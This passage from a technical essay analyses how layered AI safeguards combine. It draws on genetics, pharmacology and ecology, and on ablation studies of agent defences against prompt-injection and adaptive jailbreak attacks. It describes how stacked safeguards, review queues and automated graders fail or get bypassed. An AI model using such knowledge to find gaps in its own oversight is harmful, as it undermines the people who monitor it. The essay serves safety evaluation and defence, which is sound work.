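| Situation | Filter | Reviewers | Both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter weakens | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| After, if the reviewers kept their score | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| After, with overload | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

The result of 0.28 is lower than 0.35, the bounded sum of the filter's new score and the reviewers' old one. This is consistent with the Fréchet limits, because they apply to the safeguards' chances of holding at the time, and the reviewers' chance has fallen to 0.62. The evaluator mistakenly kept using the reviewers' score from before the overload.

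The filter lost half its strength (0.45 points), but the system lost about two-thirds of its protection (0.53 points). So the system doesn't degrade gracefully on either scale, even against a single attempt. A team able to handle 1,450 items a day would have kept its score of 0.9, but on a normal day it would score no higher than the team that was already at its limit.

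## Measurements that tell the rules apart

An attack on the whole system would have revealed that the reviewers were overloaded, which a formula applied to last month's scores would have missed. Evaluators can also use such attacks to find which aggregation rule fits a system, by weakening the safeguards on purpose, attacking the system and comparing the result with what each rule predicts.

### Choosing the scale first

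Imagine a system that stops 80% of attacks with both its safeguards intact, 40% with either one weak and 20% with both weak. In percentage points, the first weakness costs 40 and the next only 20, so the losses don't add up. In halvings, each weakness costs one and the two together cost two, so they do. The results are the same, and only the scale differs. For any positive scores,

log(s₁ × s₂) = log s₁ + log s₂,

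so multiplying on one scale is adding on another. Geneticists who ask whether two mutations interact have the same problem. In *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data*, the effects of separate mutations add, and this becomes the multiplicative rule when the trait is the logarithm of fitness.

An evaluator who picks the scales after seeing the results can therefore make those results support either rule, so evaluators have to choose the scales beforehand. One reasonable choice is to measure the outcome as the share of attacks that fail, and each safeguard's axis score as the share of attacks it stops on its own.

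Even on a fixed scale, mild weakening barely separates the rules. *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* applies two measures to the same data on pairs of mutations. If the single mutants grow at a and b times the normal rate, one measure expects the double mutant to grow at ab and the other at a + b − 1, which is the bounded sum without its cut-off at zero. The gap between the two expectations is (1 − a)(1 − b), the product of the losses. If two perfect safeguards each lose a tenth of their strength, the predictions are 0.81 and 0.80, and it would take about 12,000 attacks to tell them apart. If each loses half, the predictions are 0.25 and 0, and 11 attacks that all succeed would rule out 0.25 with 95% confidence. (Unless stated otherwise, the numbers of attacks in this section allow a 5% chance of rejecting a correct rule and a 20% chance of failing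 to reject a wrong one.)

### Two tests that work on any scale

The minimum is the wrong rule for a system if improving a safeguard that isn't the weakest changes the outcome. This holds however the outcome scale is stretched, because stretching can't turn a change into no change. An evaluator can tell which safeguard is weakest only if grades mean the same thing on every axis, but can avoid that question by improving each safeguard separately from the same starting point. Under the minimum, at most one of these improvements can raise protection, so if two of them do, the minimum is wrong however the axes are scaled. Weakening each safeguard instead doesn't work, because when two are tied for weakest, weakening either one lowers the minimum.

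Switching a safeguard off sets its score to zero without relying on anyone's grading. If the filter still reduces harm when human review is off, the product, the minimum, the bounded sum and the geometric mean are all wrong, because each gives a combined score of zero with or without the filter. If the filter makes no difference, the weighted mean is wrong, but any of the other four could still be right.

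Both tests can refute a rule but not confirm one. An evaluator who sees no change may have run too few attacks to detect a small one.

### Two safeguards in four conditions

To tell the remaining rules apart, the evaluator needs to weaken safeguards together as well as one at a time. For example, two safeguards might each score 0.9 at full strength and 0.45 when weakened. The evaluator attacks the whole system in all four combinations of full-strength and weakened safeguards, and records how often the attacks fail. The table gives the predictions and, for comparison, includes a redundant pair of safeguards that fail independently of each other.

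| Rule | Both intact | One weak | Both weak | Retained, one weak | Retained, both weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bounded sum | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Any one suffices | 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

If an experiment weakens only one safeguard, the retained fraction can't distinguish the product from the minimum, because both keep half their value. If it only weakens the pair together, the retained fraction can't distinguish the mean from the minimum. Using both experiments distinguishes all the rules in the table, because each rule has a different combination of the two retained fractions.

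Testing the intact system also helps tell the rules apart if the evaluator has tested each safeguard on the same attacks. An average always lies between the lowest and highest scores. A system that holds more often than its best safeguard must therefore have some redundancy, and a system that holds less often than its worst safeguard must need more than one safeguard to hold.

The way the evaluator weakens the safeguards can decide the result in advance. The easiest way to reduce a score from 0.9 to 0.45 is to switch the safeguard off for a random half of attackers. Suppose both safeguards are needed, and the evaluator tosses a separate coin for each. Both are then on for a quarter of attackers, so the system retains 0.25 of its protection, which matches the product. If one coin controls both safeguards, they are on together for half the attackers and the system retains 0.50, which matches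 the minimum. If the evaluator switches them off for opposite halves, the system retains nothing, which matches the bounded sum. Each result depends only on how the evaluator chose the halves, and would be the same for any two safeguards that are both needed. A useful test has to weaken safeguards the way they weaken in practice, for instance with a phrasing that gets past refusal training, a more permissive filter threshold or a smaller review team.

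With both safeguards weak, the product predicts that the system holds against 20% of attacks and the minimum predicts 45%. About 30 attacks are enough to choose between them. If the evaluator picks the product when the system holds against 9 or fewer, and the minimum otherwise, the chance of choosing wrongly is about 7% whichever rule is true. This assumes the evaluator already knows each safeguard's separate score exactly. Otherwise, the evaluator has to estimate the outcome in all four conditions, which takes about 100 attacks in each.

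Redundant safeguards need far more testing because their joint failures are rare. Showing that a joint miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent attacks without a failure, by the formula given earlier for floors. Weakening both safeguards makes joint failures frequent enough to measure, but the attacks that succeed may differ from those that would beat the safeguards at full strength.

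### Testing at several strengths

In the next table, one safeguard drops in steps while the other stays at 0.6. The steps help locate where protection starts to fail, since two levels per safeguard are too few to find that point.

| Safeguard being lowered | Product | Mean | Minimum | Bounded sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
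| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The product and the mean fall in straight lines as one safeguard's score is lowered. The minimum stays flat until that safeguard becomes the weaker of the two, and the bounded sum reaches zero while the safeguard still scores 0.4. Switching the safeguard on and off would give only the top and bottom rows, which don't show where the minimum starts to fall or where the bounded sum reaches zero.

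Real systems can also have thresholds that no rule predicts, as in the example of the reviewers who could read 200 answers a day. If the filter's score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the number of harmful answers that get through rises from 5 a day to 10. A further fall to 0.85 overfills the queue and raises the number to 42. An evaluator who tested only at 0.95 and 0.90 would miss this threshold, and a score averaged over all the levels would hide it. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* measures each of its components at 21 levels of severity in one application, but its compliance score averages over all combinations of levels.

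If none of the simple rules fits, the evaluator can estimate the exponent of a power mean. Weakening all the safeguards by the same factor says nothing about the exponent, because every power mean then falls by that factor. It does show whether a power mean can fit at all. Halving two safeguards halves every power mean but quarters the product, which is the geometric mean squared. So a sensible model is a power mean raised to a further power k, where

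k = log(fraction retained) / log(0.5)

after halving both safeguards. A retained fraction of 0.5 gives k = 1, and 0.25 gives k = 2.

The exponent has to be estimated from uneven scores, and the more uneven they are, the fewer attacks are needed. With scores of 0.9 and 0.45, the arithmetic mean is 0.675 and the geometric mean is 0.636, and telling them apart takes about 1,200 attacks. With scores of 0.9 and 0.09, the means are 0.495 and 0.285, and about 40 attacks are enough.

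### Yeast with two mutations

Geneticists have run the four-condition experiment on yeast with no mutation, with each of two mutations alone, and with both, measuring how fast each colony grows compared with normal yeast. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) uses data from a collection of more than 20 million strains to compare three predictions for the double mutant's growth rate: the product of the two single mutants' rates, the normal rate minus the sum of their losses, and the lower of the two rates.

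The product did best. Among pairs whose fitter single mutant grew at 72% of the normal rate, its median error was 0.8%. Adding the losses gave predictions that were typically 9.8% too low, and the minimum's were 16.8% too high. The product's advantage over the other two grew as the mutations became more harmful. But individual pairs varied a good deal, with the middle half of errors spanning 8 to 10 points, and large errors were more common when both mutations affected the same biological process. If one mutation has already broken a protein complex, another that breaks the same complex may do no further damage. (The choice of rule doesn't always matter so much: *Genetic landscape of T cells identifies synthetic lethality for T-ALL* tried four rules and found no material difference in its results.)

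The rule that fits best can also depend on whether the inputs are efficiencies or growth rates, as one of the growth models that Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues analysed shows. In this model a cell needs both metabolism and protein production, and divides a fixed stock of proteins between them so as to grow as fast as possible. Its growth is then proportional to the harmonic mean of the two processes' efficiencies. If the efficiencies start equal, halving one reduces growth to 0.67 of normal, and halving both reduces it to 0.50. An experimenter who measured only growth would have to predict the 0.50 from the two rates of 0.67. Multiplying them gives 0.44, which is the closest estimate, while taking the minimum gives 0.67 and adding the losses gives 0.33. Safeguards might combine in a similar way if a company moves staff to whichever one is struggling.

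### Drugs in combination

Drugs that attack the same tumour resemble redundant safeguards, since each deals with some of what the other leaves behind. Pharmacologists compare a combination's effect with two standard predictions. Bliss independence multiplies the fractions that survive each drug. In an example from *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations*, two drugs that each reduce tumour growth to 40% of normal should together reduce it to 16%. The highest single agent model predicts that the pair will do no better than the stronger drug alone, which here leaves growth at 40% of normal.

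Bliss's own formula covers both predictions. *Drug Combinations* gives it as

E = E₁ + E₂(1 − E₁)(1 − r),

where E₁ is the effect of the stronger drug, E₂ that of the weaker one, and r the correlation between susceptibility to one and susceptibility to the other. With r = 0 the formula gives independence, and with r = 1 it gives the stronger drug alone. In the example each effect is 0.6, so a correlation of 0.5 would give a combined effect of 0.72 and leave 28% of the growth.

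Ling and Huang (2020), in *Computationally predicting clinical drug combination efficacy with cancer cell line screens*, tested a version of the single-agent idea in which each patient benefits only from the drug that works best for them. Predictions from single-drug data correlated at 0.93 with the effects measured in the laboratory for more than 5,000 combinations. For 26 trials of first-line treatments, the method predicted with more than 84% accuracy whether patients would do significantly better.

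That is impressive as prediction but weaker as evidence against Bliss independence, because any formula whose result rises with each drug's separate effect will correlate with the combined effect. The two ideas can also give the same number. If each drug works in 40 of 100 patients and the responses are unrelated, 64 patients respond to at least one drug, and Bliss independence also predicts 64. Only results for each patient could show whether the drugs strengthen each other's effects or merely work in different people. An evaluator likewise has to record which safeguard stopped which attack.

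The single-drug results also have to come from comparable patients. *Additivity, Not Synergy, Underlies the Efficacy of Current Combination Regimens*, a study of bladder and other urothelial cancers, sometimes had single-drug results only for patients whose cancer had come back or resisted treatment. If a drug works better in newly treated patients, these results understate a combination's expected effect, so the combination looks better than the sum of its parts. The study found no synergy, so this bias can't explain its result. An evaluator who tests each safeguard against expert attackers but the assembled system against amateurs would make the same error, and might conclude that the safeguards reinforce each other.

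Measurements can also mislead when a response has a threshold. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes a simulated drug that has a 25% effect at a dose of 4 and a 91% effect at a dose of 8. Bliss independence predicts a 44% effect for two doses of 4, so by that standard the drug is strongly synergistic with itself. Similarly, two half-sized review teams might appear to be complementary safeguards if reviewing only works once there are enough people to clear the queue.

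### Nutrients and the law of the minimum

Liebig's law of the minimum, ecology's version of the weakest-link rule, holds that the nutrient in shortest supply relative to need limits growth. Ecologists usually test this by adding nitrogen to some samples, phosphorus to others and both to the rest. This corresponds to improving each of two safeguards alone and both together.

Liebig's law can hold even when adding both nutrients increases growth more than adding either alone. Suppose a sample has enough nitrogen for 2 units of growth and enough phosphorus for 1, and each addition supplies enough of a nutrient for 2 more units. Growth starts at 1, stays at 1 with extra nitrogen, rises to 2 with extra phosphorus, and reaches 3 with both. The joint gain of 2 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 0 and 1, even though the scarcer nutrient sets growth in every case. *Nutrient limitation of algae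 and macrophytes in streams* identified co-limitation by testing for a statistical interaction between the two nutrients. Two of its six streams counted as both phosphorus-limited and co-limited, the pattern in this example.

*A Review of the Effect of Trace Metals on Freshwater Cyanobacterial Growth* distinguishes simultaneous from independent co-limitation. In simultaneous co-limitation, adding either nutrient alone has no effect, but adding both does. Taking the minimum predicts this result when the two nutrients are equally scarce. In independent co-limitation, the organisms respond to each nutrient alone and respond more to both together. Taking the minimum rules out a response to each nutrient alone.

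Ecologists have found such responses. In *Fast Detection of Nutrient Limitation in Macroalgae and Seagrass with Nutrient-Induced Fluorescence*, starved samples of one seaweed responded only to the nutrient they lacked, as Liebig's law predicts, while freshly collected leaves of another species responded to both nutrients. *Co-limitation of N and P is more prevalent in the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau* pools many experiments and reports that independent co-limitation was more common than limitation by a single nutrient.

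But a grassland contains many species. If some lack nitrogen and others phosphorus, the grassland responds to each nutrient even though every plant in it follows the minimum rule. *Toward an ecologically meaningful view of resource stoichiometry in DOM-dominated aquatic systems* makes a similar point about plankton, whose groups differ in their needs. Likewise, if novice attackers fail only because of refusal training and experts only because of human review, improving either safeguard will stop more attackers in total, even though each attacker faces a single weakest link. Testing one kind of attacker at a time avoids mixing these effects.

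*Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium* reports the growth of a single bacterium over a grid of ammonium and phosphate levels, so species differences can't explain the results. Liebig's law fitted only where ammonium was scarce enough to strongly limit growth. At higher ammonium levels, the bacterium mostly grew more than the law predicted. Likewise, a rule that fits safeguards close to collapse may not fit them when they are working normally.

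### Experiments on AI safeguards

The nearest equivalent for AI is an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each one contributes. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) switched three safeguards for AI agents on and off in every combination. Local checks inspect what each agent reads and does. Semantic checks compare the messages between agents with written descriptions of what each may discuss. Deterministic checks, which had little effect, enforce fixed rules about message formats and routes. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against agents running GPT-5.6 Terra with the deterministic checks off. It leaves out one of the six benchmarks, on which almost no attack succeeded even without safeguards.

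| Benchmark | No checks | Local only | Semantic only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | 24.0 | 23.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| AgentLeak | 23.1 | 10.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ASB | 44.6 | 15.0 | 36.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| OverThink | 34.5 | 0.0 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TAMAS | 7.6 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| All six benchmarks | 27.1 | 7.8 | 21.7 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

The last column multiplies the fractions of attacks that survive each safeguard, as Bliss independence does. In the bottom row, local checks leave 7.8/27.1 of the successful attacks and semantic checks leave 21.7/27.1, so by this rule the two together would leave 6.2% of all attacks successful.

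The two scale-free tests rule out both multiplying the safeguards' scores and taking their minimum. Semantic checks reduce attacks even with local checks off, which wouldn't happen if the scores multiplied. Each kind of check also helps when added alone, so the minimum is wrong too. This holds within AgentLeak and within ASB, so it doesn't come merely from mixing benchmarks. Both results are expected because the system acts on the strictest verdict and any one check can block an action.

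It is harder to tell whether the two kinds of check fail independently. In the pooled figures, the pair's measured rate is 5.1%, better than the 6.2% expected if they did. But multiplying within each benchmark and then averaging gives an expected rate of 4.5%, so by that calculation the pair does slightly worse than expected. Taking the better safeguard on each benchmark gives 5.4%. The measured rate has a margin of error of 0.6 points, so it is consistent with both 4.5% and 5.4%. Pharmacologists have the same difficulty distinguishing drugs whose effects combine from drugs that suit different patients.

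Results can differ when attackers adapt. Alotaibi and Ahmed let an automated attacker optimise its prompts against seven safeguards, separately and stacked together, on two older open models. On the less resistant model, attacks on the full stack succeeded for 2.3% of harmful requests. Without the strongest safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers, the figure rose to 57.3%. The individual scores of the other six safeguards did not predict how little they would add. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

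Their results also show why each safeguard needs to be compared with an undefended model. Tested singly, the six weaker safeguards let through 65% to 75% of attacks. Multiplying those six rates predicts that only 14% would get past all of them. But 74% of attacks succeeded against the model with no safeguards, so the multiplication counts the model's own resistance six times. Dividing each rate by 74% before multiplying them together, then multiplying the result by 74%, gives 64%, much closer to the measured 57.3%.

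When all the safeguards ran together, they refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none of them refused when tested alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or how the model answers it, so the others received different inputs than in the separate tests.

Other AI experiments provide less complete evidence. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) tested two safeguards singly and together, and found that the pair cut successful attacks on AI agents from 17.6% to 1.75%. On the benchmarks and agent that Kachuee and colleagues used, LlamaFirewall cut successful attacks only from 27.1% to 22.1%, so its strength depends heavily on the test. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compares two separate defences with a system that has both plus two extra controls, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of combining the two defences. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that combining filtered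 training data with circuit-breaking, a technique that acts on a model's internal representations, helped against some kinds of attack but made little difference to others.

All of these experiments add or remove whole safeguards. No published experiment appears to weaken two AI safeguards by degrees, separately and together, and measure the effect on the whole system. The AI evidence can therefore show whether safeguards are redundant, but it provides little information about what happens when safeguards partly fail.

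### Errors that scores share

Even a well-designed experiment can give false confidence if the scores share errors. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* gives an example of two AI agents whose scores, 0.913 and 0.906, multiply to 0.827. Both scores come from the same 300 test cases, so an unusually easy sample raises both, and their errors have a correlation of 0.71. The correct 95% interval for the product is 0.787 to 0.867. Treating the errors as independent gives 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. If the pass mark were 0.79, the system would pass based on the narrow interval, but the correct interval extends below the mark, so the result would be uncertain.

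When two scores contribute equally to the uncertainty, a correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies the width of the interval by √(1 + ρ), or 1.31 here. In a separate simulation of two checks on an AI agent, one before it acts and one after, the correlation was 0.31 and the interval that assumed independence was 11% too narrow. A negative correlation makes such an interval too wide.

Shared errors are an advantage in comparisons. An easy set of attacks makes the system look safer than it is both before and after a safeguard weakens, so part of the error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. If the two results also had a correlation of 0.71, the interval for their difference would be 46% narrower than with separate sets of attacks. The four conditions of the two-safeguard design should therefore use the same attacks, as long as the attackers don't learn from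 earlier attempts.

They should also use the same question format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested AI models on the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the safety score by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also changed the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the open ones. The higher scores therefore reflect the whole change in procedure and don't show that the models became safer. But shifts this large could be mistaken for a change in a safeguard. In the two-safeguard design, the product (0.405) and the minimum (0.45) differ by only 4.5 points when one safeguard is weak.

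The software around a model can change the format without the evaluator noticing. Gringras tested one arrangement that split a question among several copies of the model and usually dropped the answer options in the process. This arrangement lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average, but on the sycophancy test it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single composite would rank models across these tests and arrangements, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether such a composite is nearly worthless or very good.

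Grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same responses to the same automated grader twice, and in 4.7% of cases its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed. That hardly affects a comparison between 2% and 57%. But if a grader wrongly reports a failure in one case out of 200, it will report about 15 failures in 3,000 attacks on a perfect system, and the evaluator can't confirm a joint miss rate below 1 in 1,000 without checking each of them by hand. Missed failures are worse, because the evaluator has no reported failure to check. On a sample that Alotaibi and Ahmed weighted towards difficult cases, the grader found only 69% of the successful attacks that a human annotator identified. With a grader like that, the evaluator would need about 4,300 attacks without a reported failure instead of 3,000.
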